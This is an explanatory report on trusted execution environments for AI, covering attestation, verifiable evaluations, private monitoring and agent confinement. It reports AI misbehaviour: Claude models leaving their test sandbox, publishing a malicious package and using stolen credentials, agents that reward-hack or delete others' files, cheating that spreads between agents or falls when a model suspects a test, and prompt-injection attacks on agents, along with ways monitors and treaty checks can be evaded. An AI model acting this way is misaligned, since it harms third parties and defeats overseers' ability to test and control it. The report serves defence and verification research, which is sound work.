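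A test can only measure resistance to the attacks it includes. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* uses long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. PromptArmor, a security company with an interest in finding such weaknesses, says its benchmark is the only one whose attacks are known to have succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Even allowing for that interest, a perfect score on the other tests would be weak evidence that a model can resist every attack.

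A system can satisfy the fourth and fifth integrity questions and still be open to prompt injection. The host delivered the letter exactly as written and the reply came from the right program, but the letter contained a hidden instruction, which was delivered with the rest of the text.

### Harmful behaviour that nobody planted

A model can also learn harmful behaviour without an attacker. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The instructions gave each model a fictional target to attack and said it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it connected.

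In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 found a disposable email service, registered an account with PyPI (the public repository for most Python software), and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed it. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to get into a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not.

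Anthropic investigated by restarting the model from points in the record and editing the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but didn't meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased and that it had pursued its task recklessly. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

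These tests ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public products, and the company thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. But its pre-release checks hadn't shown that the problem was this severe. A TEE would have made no difference, because the genuine Mythos 5 weights produced every command, and nobody had tampered with the model's memory or messages.

Models also misbehave in milder ways during ordinary tasks, for example by reward hacking, which means cheating to satisfy a test or target without doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes how Gray Swan measured reward hacking in 25 scenarios, with repeated runs. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up shared storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using.

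| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The last figure comes from Faisal and the others from Gray Swan. A TEE could run any of these models and produce an equally valid attestation. A customer could use the hash to identify which model was running, and could look up its test results if the laboratory or tester had published the hash with them.

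Even a good test result may not carry over to a new setting. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% copied it. On a new problem with no teammates' work visible, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. This can happen without any change to the weights, so an agent with the same hash can behave well in one team and badly in another.

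Tests can also mislead when a model cheats. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. It warns that a model may seem able to do a difficult task when it has exploited the test.

When a model causes harm through learned misbehaviour, all five questions about interference still have satisfactory answers. The harm comes from a tendency that the approved model acquired in training, which its developers didn't want and may not have found.

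### Bugs in the software around the model

The software that runs a model is large and often has flaws. *MVTEE* (Qin and Gu, 2025) counts more than 140 memory flaws in the machine-learning framework TensorFlow since 2019. Suppose a library reserves space for 1,000 numbers, and a specially made input causes it to write 1,200. The extra 200 overwrite whatever comes next in memory, which might include the address of the next instruction to run. An attacker who controls those numbers could take over the program.

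A TEE doesn't stop this because its access checks depend on where the code is running. The library belongs to the protected program, so the processor allows it to write to the program's memory, even if the write is a mistake. TEE designers left such bugs out of the threat model because the customer would have the same bugs on their own computer. Qin and Gu object that this places an unrealistic burden on developers, who would have to find every flaw in advance.

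They designed MVTEE to detect an attack on one version of the software by comparing it with others. It works in four steps:

1. Before deployment, a tool cuts the neural network into a series of parts.
2. The tool builds several versions of each part. They compute the same function but use different software, such as another mathematics library or extra memory checks.
3. Each version runs in its own TEE. A small monitor program in a separate TEE checks their attestations and gives them their decryption keys.
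4. The monitor sends the same input to every version of a part, compares the outputs, and passes the result to the next part if they agree.

The comparison has to allow for rounding. If two versions return 0.7102 and 0.7103, the monitor can accept both, but a third that returns 0.0200 suggests a fault or an attack. By default, all versions must agree. A faster mode continues once a majority agrees, then reacts at the next checkpoint if a late result differs.

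An attack called FrameFlip changes vulnerable bits in OpenBLAS, a common mathematics library. The same model running with a different library would still give the right answer, so comparing the two outputs would reveal the attack.

Qin and Gu measured MVTEE's speed on seven image classifiers, using Intel processors without GPUs. When they ran three versions of one part and processed one batch at a time, throughput fell to between 40% and 80% of the original model's. When several batches moved through the parts at once, as on an assembly line, throughput was between 82% and 209% higher than the original's. The gain comes from overlapping the batches, which the original model didn't do. The extra versions also need more processors and memory. With three parts protected in this way, throughput was between 86% and 111% of the original's.

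The evidence for MVTEE's security is less direct. Qin and Gu match types of known TensorFlow flaws with versions that should resist them. MVTEE would miss a flaw shared by every version and might miss an attack that copied a prompt without changing the answer, although it also limits the requests each version can make to the operating system. Qin and Gu have not yet adapted MVTEE to GPUs or tested it on large language models.

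MVTEE also excludes backdoors from its scope. Every version of the medical model would use the same weights and leave out the same penicillin allergy, so the monitor would detect no difference between their outputs.

If an attacker exploits a bug in the approved software, the answer to the first integrity question is still yes, because that software did load. The second question is whether anyone altered the software's memory. The attacker did, by making the program alter its own memory, although the host did not.

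### Harms that a TEE does limit

A TEE can limit harm when an outsider tampers with the model after the laboratory has approved it. Suppose the medical model was clean when the laboratory published its hash, and an administrator at the provider later added the KX-41 backdoor to the stored file. The altered model would affect the doctor's summaries in the same way if it ran, but the loader would compute a different hash and refuse to run it. Qin and Gu likewise note that attestation and isolation help against tampering with a model before it loads.

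| Harm | Effect of an intact TEE |
|---|---|
| Someone alters the weights after approval | Detects it at loading, if the loader checks the weights' hash |
| The host changes weights in memory | Blocks or detects changes made by software |
| The host adds an instruction to the prompt | Prevents it, if the user encrypts the prompt to the TEE |
| An attacker uses the weights to design adversarial inputs | Makes this harder by hiding secret weights, but the attacker can still experiment with queries or a similar model |
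| An attacker exploits the serving software | Doesn't prevent it; separate TEEs can contain some of the damage |
| Poisoned data creates a backdoor before approval | None |
| The user's own document contains hidden instructions | None |
| The model learns to cheat or act recklessly | None |

The last three need other defences, such as testing the model before approval and limiting what it can do while it runs.

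### Attestation as evidence after a failure

The best argument for attestation in these cases is that it establishes which model ran. Suppose a patient has an allergic reaction to penicillin, and the hospital finds that the AI summary left out the allergy. On an ordinary server, the laboratory could blame the provider for changing the model, and the provider could blame the laboratory for training it badly. If the hospital has a valid attestation report with the weights' hash, and the hardware is sound, the provider can use the report to show that it ran the laboratory's model.

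Investigators can then study the same weights. They could resend the letter, removing one line at a time, and discover that the allergy reappears when KX-41 is gone. Anthropic used a similar method in its investigation, restarting its models with edited evidence. Investigators could conclude much less from the experiment if they didn't know whether they had the right model.

The laboratory can also recall the model by removing the hash from its approved list. The key service then stops releasing the key for those weights, and users' laptops reject any server still running them, as long as the laptops check the current list. The hospital can search its saved reports for the hash and review the affected summaries. But if the weights are public, anyone can keep using a copy outside this system.

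This works only if someone has kept the right records. An ordinary attestation report identifies the program and its public key, but not the answers it later gives. A saved TLS connection doesn't settle the matter either, because both sides have the keys that authenticate its messages, so the hospital could have written the summary itself. The TEE would have to sign each exchange:

τ = Sign(k, H(prompt) ‖ H(answer) ‖ H(W))

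Here k is the private key that matches the public key in the report, and W is the weights. The hospital keeps the letter and the summary. The provider needs to store only hashes and signatures, so it can still promise not to keep prompts. To reproduce the summary exactly, investigators might also need the software's settings and the random numbers it used to choose words.

Knowing which model ran doesn't explain why it failed. Anthropic knew which models were involved in its incidents. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described three of them as closer to operational failures. By September, Anthropic had decided that the models' reasoning was biased and that its earlier claims about their beliefs had been too strong, but it still couldn't find a single root cause in the training of Mythos 5. It also needed full transcripts to find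 the incidents. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a fourth incident, and it later searched about 481 million. A provider couldn't do this kind of search on a private service that keeps no transcripts.

Attestation also does not identify who poisoned the data. Stoica and colleagues proposed in 2017 that AI systems should record where their data came from, so that developers could trace a change in behaviour to the source that caused it. For the medical model, such a record might lead from the KX-41 summaries to the contractor who supplied them, but for 250 documents on public websites it might lead only to an anonymous account.

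Attestation therefore deters some people more than others. A provider that expects an investigation has good reason not to swap the model, and a laboratory that can't shift the blame has reason to test more carefully. An anonymous poisoner or someone who writes a malicious letter has much less to fear. A recall can protect later patients, but it comes too late for the first patient, who has already had the allergic reaction.

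## Proving that a model was tested

Before a hospital uses a model to summarise letters, it needs to know how often the model leaves out an allergy. AI laboratories publish test results, but the hospital usually has to trust that the laboratory ran the whole test, reported the real score and now serves the model it tested. If the laboratory runs the test inside a TEE, the hardware can sign a statement that links the score to the model.

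*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) was an early call for this kind of evidence. It recommended work on secure hardware for machine learning as one way to let outsiders check AI developers' claims.

### What the TEE signs

Suppose an independent auditor has 10,000 patients' letters that mention drug allergies, and a laboratory wants to prove how well its model summarises them. The test has five steps:

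1. A TEE starts a public program, and the laboratory and the auditor both check its attestation report.
2. The laboratory encrypts the model's weights so that only the TEE can decrypt them. The auditor does the same with the letters and the test code, which looks for each patient's allergies in the summary.
3. The program decrypts the weights, letters and test code, and hashes each of them.
4. It runs the test and computes the score.
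5. It asks the hardware to sign a second report, which contains the program's measurement and the value d:

d = H(H(W) ‖ H(T) ‖ H(C) ‖ s ‖ n)

Here W is the weights, T is the test set, C is the test code, s is the score, and n is a nonce that the auditor chose for this test. Leaving out any of them would make it possible to cheat:

| Missing from d | What someone could do |
|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | Test a good model and serve a worse one |
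| Hash of the test set | Use easier letters |
| Hash of the test code | Count fewer summaries as failures |
| Score | Attach a better score to a genuine signature |
| Nonce | Present an old result as a new one |

The test doesn't reveal the model's weights to the auditor or the letters to the laboratory. Keeping the letters secret also protects the test, because the laboratory could otherwise train its model on them.

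A dishonest auditor could write test code that hides part of the model's weights in its output, so the program should release only a final score. A count of failures among 10,000 letters has 10,001 possible values, so each run can reveal at most about 13 bits through the score. A model with seven billion weights, stored at two bytes each, contains 112 billion bits.

### Checking that the served model is the tested one

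*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes how a user can connect a test result to a later answer. The TEE that runs the test publishes the score and the signed report in a transparency log. A second TEE that will serve the model downloads them and includes them in its own report. When the laboratory loads the weights, the serving program hashes them and stops if the hash differs from the one in the test report.

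The doctor's laptop checks both reports before sending a letter. The summary comes back with a fresh signed report that covers the weights' hash, the letter, the summary and the score. If the summary is bad, the doctor can show a regulator that it came from a model that passed the test.

Whoever checks the test result can't see the secret test data, so someone has to vouch for it. In this design, the auditor and the regulator agree on the test code and data beforehand.

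The paper's pseudocode would need changes before anyone used it. It leaves out protection against replay, as Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge. In the test step, it signs the hashes of the model and the test but not the score, although the paper's text describes the attestation as binding all three together. An implementation that followed the pseudocode exactly would let someone publish a different score beside a genuine signature.

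### From small classifiers to language models

Developers already publish model cards, which briefly describe how they trained and tested a model, and datasheets about the training data. Readers have to trust whoever wrote these documents. A developer can instead send the model to an outside certifier, but the certifier then sees the weights.

*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) used SGX enclaves to make these documents verifiable. It also proposed "inference cards", which link one output to the model and input that produced it, and used the term "property cards" for all three kinds of document. A Python script inside the enclave measures a property, and the hardware signs the result as part of the card. The property can be the model's accuracy or a measure of fairness, such as the difference in how often the model gives two groups a particular answer. To measure robustness,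 the enclave creates adversarial examples from the test set and checks the model's accuracy on them.

The models were small, with at most 14.7 million weights. They predicted people's incomes from census records, estimated from photographs whether someone was under 30, and classified film reviews as positive or negative. Measuring and signing accuracy added at most 0.35% to the time the same test took in SGX. The longest test took about 109 minutes, and the extra work took 0.14 seconds.

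Signing every answer added more overhead, because a small model can answer faster than the hardware can sign. One census model answered in less than a millisecond, while the hardware took 29 milliseconds to sign. Duddu and colleagues reduced the delay by having the hardware attest a key once and then using that key to sign each answer in software, which took less than 5 milliseconds.

Schnabl and colleagues then tested a language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. Their enclave had no GPU and limited memory, so they used a version with 4-bit weights. They ran 500 prompts from each of three tests: multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects; news articles to summarise; and user messages that might provoke toxic replies. The model answered 51.4% of the MMLU questions correctly and gave toxic replies to 2.4% of the messages.

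The enclave produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an unprotected GPU. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same number of processor cores without an enclave, and $0.12 on the GPU. The enclave therefore cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper reports 21.7 times, but that is the ratio for the processor without an enclave. Most of the difference comes from running a language model without a GPU, and Schnabl and colleagues expected a confidential GPU to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

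*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) uses an NVIDIA H100 confidential GPU with Intel TDX and can attest test results as well as training, fine-tuning, quantization and whole chat sessions. For a test, the signed evidence covers the model, the test set, the score and the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens). It also includes the GPU's own report, so a verifier can reject a test that ran on an unprotected GPU.

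Large datasets needed a new kind of hash. A dataset that doesn't fit in protected memory stays on a disk that the host controls, and the host could change a record after the TEE has hashed it. The program therefore hashes each record when it reads it. But training software usually reads records in random order, and a running hash would give a different result for each order. Chantasantitam and colleagues instead turn each record x<sub>i</sub> and its position i into a number and multiply the numbers:

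D = h(x<sub>1</sub> ‖ 1) × h(x<sub>2</sub> ‖ 2) × … × h(x<sub>N</sub> ‖ N) mod q

Here q is a large prime. The order of multiplication doesn't affect the answer. For example, if q is 11 and three records give the numbers 3, 5 and 4, the product is 60 and the remainder is 5 in any order. Including the position prevents the host from swapping two records without changing D.

The team tested three language models with about four to eight billion weights. On MMLU, hashing and signing took up 0.9% to 2.5% of the running time when the test set was in protected memory, and 7.7% to 11.2% when it was on disk. For Llama-3.1-8B with the test set in memory, they lengthened the test from 7.73 to 7.93 minutes. These figures don't include the slowdown from TDX and the GPU's confidential mode, because the comparison runs used both. Even with that slowdown, the total overhead is probably far below the fivefold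 overhead that Schnabl and colleagues expected.

| | Duddu and colleagues | Schnabl and colleagues | Chantasantitam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system attests | Training data, training, accuracy, fairness, robustness, single answers | Quantization, test results, single answers | Data preparation, training, fine-tuning, quantization, test results, answers and chats |
| Hardware | Intel SGX | AWS Nitro Enclaves | Intel TDX and NVIDIA H100 |
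| Largest model | 14.7 million weights | 8 billion weights, 4-bit | 8 billion weights |
| Cost of an attested test | Up to 0.35% more time than SGX alone | 2.2 times the cost of the same number of cores without an enclave | 0.1% to 11.2% of running time, beyond the cost of TDX |

Chantasantitam and colleagues also checked a mathematical model of their protocol with Tamarin, a tool that searches for possible attacks. Tamarin found none, but the analysis excludes physical attacks and assumes that the hardware works. Someone who could forge a TDX report, as the DDRop researchers did, could sign any score they liked.

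### The cost of a proof without trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation was correct without revealing its secret inputs. In principle, a laboratory could use one to prove that a hidden model achieved a certain score. The proof relies on mathematics, so the user doesn't have to trust a chip maker, and a device on the memory bus can't help anyone forge it.

The disadvantage of such proofs is the computing time. Duddu and colleagues cite a proof of training for logistic regression, a much simpler method than a neural network, where one pass through about 262,000 records took 72 seconds, including the proof. For the image classifier VGG11, Chantasantitam and colleagues cite about 15 minutes for a single training step. In Laminator's tests, an SGX enclave trained a VGG11 model for ten full passes through about 12,000 photographs in 311 minutes, and the attestation added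 1.2 seconds.

These figures are for proving training, which takes more computation than testing the same model on the same data. None of the three papers reports how long a zero-knowledge proof of a language model's test score takes, although Schnabl and colleagues describe existing proofs of a model's answers as orders of magnitude slower. A TEE is also easier to adapt, since the auditor can change the test by editing ordinary code. A zero-knowledge proof needs the test in a special mathematical form, which is difficult for some steps in a neural network.

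For now, a TEE is the practical choice for testing a large language model. A zero-knowledge proof could still make sense for a small model in a dispute where neither side trusts the hardware.

### What no failures in 10,000 letters means

Suppose the medical model passes the auditor's test without missing an allergy in any of the 10,000 letters. If the true failure rate is p and the letters are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)<sup>10,000</sup>. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

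(1 − p)<sup>10,000</sup> = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/10,000 = 0.03%

The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. That is a strong result, but a hospital group that summarises 100,000 letters a month could still have up to 30 missed allergies a month.

The calculation requires the letters to be independent. If the auditor made the 10,000 letters by changing the names and dates in 100 originals, the model might succeed on every copy of an original or fail on every copy. The test would then give only about 100 independent results, and the bound would rise to about 3%.

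The bound also applies only to letters drawn the same way as the test letters. The backdoored model from the previous section leaves out allergies when a letter contains the code KX-41. If one letter in 100,000 contains that code, a random sample of 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of including one. An attacker could also choose a phrase that never appears in ordinary letters and add it only to a target's letter. The model would then get a perfect score on the test, and the TEE would correctly sign that score.

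A score also depends on how the test code counts. When Schnabl and colleagues ran MMLU questions in an enclave, the code couldn't parse some of the replies. Counting those replies as wrong gave an accuracy of 51.4%, and excluding them gave 57.4%. A TEE would sign either figure, so the user needs to know both the test code's hash and what the code does. If the code detected only half of the missed allergies, the bound in the medical example would double to 0.06%.

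The hospital might also use the model differently from how the auditor tested it. The hash of the weights doesn't cover the standing instructions a service gives its model, the tools the model can use, or the setting that controls how varied its answers are. The TEE has to sign these separately, or they have to be part of the measured program.

Testing a smaller version of a model creates a similar problem. Schnabl and colleagues used a TEE to quantize a model and sign the hashes of both versions, so that a test of the smaller version can stand in for a test of the original. The signature proves that the smaller version came from the original, but the two can still behave differently. In their tests, the 16-bit model scored 58.9% on MMLU and the 4-bit model in the enclave scored 51.4%, though the two runs also differed in how much text the model could take in at once.

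### Publishing only the best run

A laboratory can mislead people with genuine scores by repeating a test and publishing only the best result. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same model can pass one run and fail the next. A model with a failure rate of 0.03% has about a 5% chance of handling 10,000 letters without a failure. If the laboratory runs the test 20 times, the chance of at least one perfect run is about 64%.

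Chantasantitam and colleagues discuss this problem for single answers and suggest that the verifier publish expiring nonces or ask for a signed record of the whole chat. For other operations, they recommend a timestamp, because the verifier may not be present when the test runs. A timestamp shows when the published run took place, but it doesn't reveal earlier runs that the laboratory discarded.

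The laboratory could also switch off the TEE before the TEE publishes a bad score, since a TEE can't force the host to keep it running. One remedy is to record every test in a public log before it starts. The program in *Attestable Audits* already publishes a report on its public key before it receives the model. If the log kept those reports, the auditor could see which tests started but never produced a score, and ask why.

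### Models that suspect a test

Even an honestly run test can give misleading results if the model behaves differently when it detects signs of testing. Detecting those signs doesn't always change a model's answers, so an auditor needs to know whether it does.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses evidence from Anthropic's own report on its model Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used tools that examine a model's internal state, and scored each test transcript for signs that awareness of a test had affected a concrete choice. It found such signs in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. cheema objects that the report gives little indication of how far, or in which direction, this changed the model's behaviour.

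A small experiment suggests that one sentence in a prompt can change a test result almost fivefold. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line explaining that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the work very tentative and chose this comparison because it had seemed the most telling in earlier tests, so the result doesn't give a general rate.

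The statistical bound assumes that the model treats test letters and real letters alike, so it is weaker if the model can recognise a test and behave differently. Keeping the test questions secret doesn't solve the problem, because a model can recognise an unfamiliar question as a test from its style or setting.

An auditor could run the test with and without such a line and have the TEE sign both scores. A large gap would give users a reason not to rely on the better score. A small gap would be harder to interpret, because the model might treat both versions as tests. It would probably be less likely to do so if the letters were real rather than invented, and with patients' permission, a TEE could run the test on real letters without revealing them to the laboratory.

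## Restraining a model from inside the protected environment

Providers often learn that a model is malfunctioning, or that a customer is misusing it, by reading prompts and outputs. A TEE that works as intended prevents them from reading either. If the doctor's laptop encrypts a letter so that only the TEE can read it, the provider can't see that the summaries have started leaving out allergies. It also can't see that another customer is asking for help with a weapon. The usual solution is to move the checks inside the TEE with the model. Some research systems also restrict what the model or program inside can do.

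### Monitoring conversations the provider can't read

Privacy and monitoring already conflict on services without TEEs. *Auditor in a box*, an essay with a working prototype, describes the problem under zero data retention, where a laboratory deletes each prompt after answering and so can check only one query at a time. It can't notice a series of harmless-looking questions that are dangerous together, or a jailbreak that a user builds up over a conversation. A laboratory that keeps everything can look for such patterns, but its customers can't tell what else it looks for. The same classifier could search for weapon recipes or political opinions, depending on a description that customers never see.

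A classifier inside the TEE can read the conversation and release only a verdict, but this doesn't remove the need for trust. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* reports that Apple, Google and Meta already run private AI services, and warns that users of such services still have to trust the abuse-monitoring systems, among other things.

The published designs focus mostly on keeping the operator out. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) reviews those of Apple, WhatsApp, Google and Tinfoil. Such designs often leave out remote login and the command shell, and try to stop anyone from sending a chosen user's requests to a special server. These measures also remove the ordinary ways of investigating a complaint. Gloria Z suggests adding safety rules to the same measured software. Every prompt would have to go through a classifier, and a second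 private system would decide how to handle anything it flagged. An auditor could then use attestation to confirm that the program included the classifier, without reading any conversations.

*Auditor in a box* extends this to stored conversations:

1. The customer and the laboratory sign a plan that fixes which questions the laboratory may ask about the conversations and what form the answers take.
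2. A TEE creates a key pair and publishes the public key with its attestation.
3. The laboratory encrypts each conversation with that key and stores only the ciphertext.
4. When the laboratory asks a question, the TEE checks it against the plan, decrypts the conversations, runs an open-source language model on them and releases only the agreed answer.

*Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* describes the same kind of protocol, in which both sides must sign again to change the scope. Encrypted storage would let a laboratory search past conversations for a problem it had just discovered, as Anthropic did after its security tests. But unless the original model also runs in a TEE, the laboratory handles each conversation in readable form before encrypting it, so the customer has to trust it not to keep a readable copy.

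The plan can limit each answer to a single bit, such as yes or no. But twenty such answers can distinguish about a million possibilities, so a laboratory free to choose its questions could still work out a good deal about a customer. The plan therefore also has to limit the subject and number of questions.

The model in the TEE will sometimes flag innocent conversations. *Auditor in a box* proposes an appeal, in which the customer supplies more context and the TEE runs the check again. It optimistically assumes that a wrongly flagged customer will always have evidence to clear themselves, but someone who asked an ambiguous question out of curiosity may have no way to prove it.

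A customer might also put text in a conversation to mislead the classifier. Because the model is public, the customer can practise on a copy. Suggested defences include choosing at random among several models and letting each side add a private filter. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) also puts an AI auditor in a TEE. It accepts that the auditor will read untrusted text, but records any injected instructions in a signed transcript. The transcript could help someone discover the deception later, but it doesn't correct the original verdict.

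### Monitoring for regulators and treaties

Governments could use the same method to check AI companies, or each other. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists TEEs as one way a regulator or treaty body could confirm claims about computing without direct access to a model's proprietary details. For example, a company might have to show that a data centre runs only approved models, with their safety filters on.

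Gloria Z argues for this approach partly on economic grounds. Regulators usually have to force companies to build inspection systems, but companies are already building attested private services because customers want them. An inspector could make the same checks as a customer's phone. Gloria Z also argues that this kind of monitoring could avoid mass surveillance, since the inspector examines how the software handles data without seeing the data.

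The technology isn't yet widely available to customers. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, examined four vendors and found that none offered NVIDIA's confidential computing through their APIs. It estimates that within two to three years, companies could comply with a requirement to run models in TEEs by adapting existing infrastructure.

Gloria Z sets out several difficulties. The measurement has to cover everything that affects the model's behaviour, including settings that could switch off a filter. Inspectors must be able to examine software that companies want to keep partly secret, and they must trust the few chip makers that certify attestation keys.

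Completeness is harder still, because an attestation describes only one confidential virtual machine, and the operator can start another without the filter. If an operator has 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, and hides 1% of that capacity, the hidden part performs 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second. In under four months it would reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a limit in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Inspectors would need other evidence, such as power use, network traffic, or surprise tests of what is in a GPU's memory. Gloria Z says no settled design exists for this.

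Under a treaty, the government that might cheat also controls the data centre. The DDRop attack needs only cheap parts and one visit to the server, which a government could easily arrange in its own data centre. Gloria Z considers the security problems fixable and recommends chips with open designs. Until such chips exist, attestation looks much more useful for checking a company that rents its servers from someone else than for checking a country that owns them.

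### Confining a program the user doesn't trust

An ordinary TEE protects a program from the host but doesn't restrict the program. *Ryoan* (Hunt, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) assumes that the user trusts neither the host nor the program. Its examples include a company that analyses customers' genetic data and might want to keep a copy.

Ryoan puts a sandbox inside an SGX enclave and runs the untrusted program inside the sandbox. The processor attests the sandbox, and the sandbox checks the program's signature. The user then needs to trust only SGX and the sandbox, even if the program's supplier also owns the server.

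Even with the network blocked, a malicious program can leak data by signalling to the host indirectly. For example, it could encode ten bits of the patient's letter by choosing one of 1,024 lengths for its encrypted output. Ryoan prevents this by calculating the output's size from the input's size and padding or cutting the output to fit. Once the program has received the letter, Ryoan also blocks all its requests to the operating system and gives it temporary files in protected memory instead.

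The program could also signal by choosing when to finish. A choice of eight finishing times reveals three bits. Ryoan lets the program process each input only once and then resets the program's memory, so it can't accumulate secrets across requests or leak a letter bit by bit over many attempts. The prototype didn't enforce a fixed processing time, and Hunt and colleagues left hardware side channels, such as cache timing, out of scope.

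They tested four services on a laptop, simulating some SGX features that weren't yet available. Running time rose by 27% for image recognition, 48% for email filtering and 91% for translation. It rose by 419% for a simple health classifier, which needed only about a millisecond per request, so fixed overhead made up most of its running time.

Ryoan could stop a summarising program from sending the patient's letter to the program's supplier, but not from leaving out the penicillin allergy. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that Ryoan can't verify that programs do what they claim, although it gives the user a record of which programs processed the data.

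Loading a model from an unknown supplier can be dangerous. Python programs often store models in pickle, a format that can run hidden code when someone loads the file. Inside an enclave, that code could read the user's data. *Trusted Yet Flexible* (Steiakakis and Vasiliadis, 2026) therefore allows only models in ONNX, a format that describes a network as a list of standard mathematical operations and their weights. A program in the enclave carries out those operations, so the model supplies only data and runs no code of its own.

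The tests covered 13 models, from 31 MB to 830 MB, on a desktop processor with the original SGX. With the model already in memory, SGX added about 17% to the time for a small image classifier and 97% for a large one. A version written in Rust, a lower-level language, had an overhead of 265% on larger workloads. Loading from disk was much slower in SGX. One classifier took 8.1 seconds to load and answer, compared with 0.3 seconds outside it.

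ONNX removes one way to attack the user through a model, provided the program that reads the file has no exploitable bugs. A backdoor in the weights would still work, because it needs only the ordinary multiplications and additions that the format allows. Steiakakis and Vasiliadis leave automatic checks of the model's structure to future work.

### Rules for an agent's actions

An AI agent couldn't do its job under Ryoan's restrictions because it has to look things up and contact other services. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a system that lets agents do this under supervision. Omega combines an AMD SEV-SNP confidential virtual machine with an NVIDIA H100 in confidential mode.

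Omega runs many agents in one virtual machine because a separate machine for each would be slow and wasteful. A confidential virtual machine took about 18 seconds to start, and an AMD server can run only about 500 at once. Sharing a machine means that the agents need protection from one another, and that the supervising software needs protection from all of them. The design uses AMD's virtual machine privilege levels, which give software inside the same machine different rights to its memory:

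| Level | Software | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A small trusted monitor | Measures the software at startup and sets the other levels' memory permissions |
| 1 | The platform and the orchestrator | Start agents, check their requests, and control the network, storage and GPU |
| 2 | Agents and the language model | Do the task, and ask level 1 for anything outside their own memory |

The processor enforces the privilege levels through the reverse map table, which records what each level may do with each page of memory. The system is designed so that an agent that an attacker has taken over still can't switch off the program that checks its requests. Bodea and colleagues tested a prototype without the privilege levels or the measured startup, so their attack results don't show that this isolation works. They estimated that switching between levels would add at most 0.03% to the running time.

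#### Attesting all the parts

An agent's behaviour depends on components from several suppliers. A company might take a model from one laboratory, add an adapter (a small set of extra weights that customises the model), and connect it to tools run by others. Omega's reports therefore cover the model, adapter, agent code and rules, along with the user's request and the result. Omega also requires outside tools' identities to be checked before an agent uses them.

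Measuring everything for every request would take too long. Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds. So Omega saves these measurements and adds only what is new, which takes about 0.2 seconds for a request and its result. A proof in Tamarin shows that if a report is valid, a genuine Omega system computed the result, assuming that the hardware's own attestation works.

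#### Checking each tool call

Omega checks the model's tool calls and its messages to other agents, but doesn't control what the model writes while planning them. Rules can restrict which tool the agent calls, which server it contacts, what values it sends and how often it makes the call. They can also require the user's permission.

Suppose the doctor's agent is allowed to open one patient's file and send one message to an address at the hospital. The letter contains hidden instructions to collect other patients' records and send them elsewhere. The model might follow them, but the orchestrator would block access to the other files and reject the outside address. Each check took about 40 milliseconds, less than 2.5% of the time needed to serve a model request.

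Omega also logs the agent's model requests, tool calls and the decision on each one, in a format that reveals later changes. The user gets the relevant part of the log with the result. If a patient's records did go to the wrong hospital department, investigators could see which call sent them and which rule allowed it. A separate store holds the agent's long-term memory and numbers each entry with a trusted counter, so the host can't return an old version unnoticed.

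Bodea and colleagues tested five kinds of attack using GPT OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They put malicious instructions in the model's context, and simulated tools reported whether the model followed them.

| Attack | Example | Success without rules | Success with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking data | Emailing secret keys to a stranger | 99.5% | 0% |
| Repeating an action | Buying two guitars instead of one | 90% | 0% |
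| Opening a forbidden file | Reading a file the agent was told to avoid | 100% | 0% |
| Using a forbidden tool | Displaying the user's login details | 99.5% | 0% |
| Changing an action | Adding 1,000 to a payment | 100% | 0%, if the user refuses permission |

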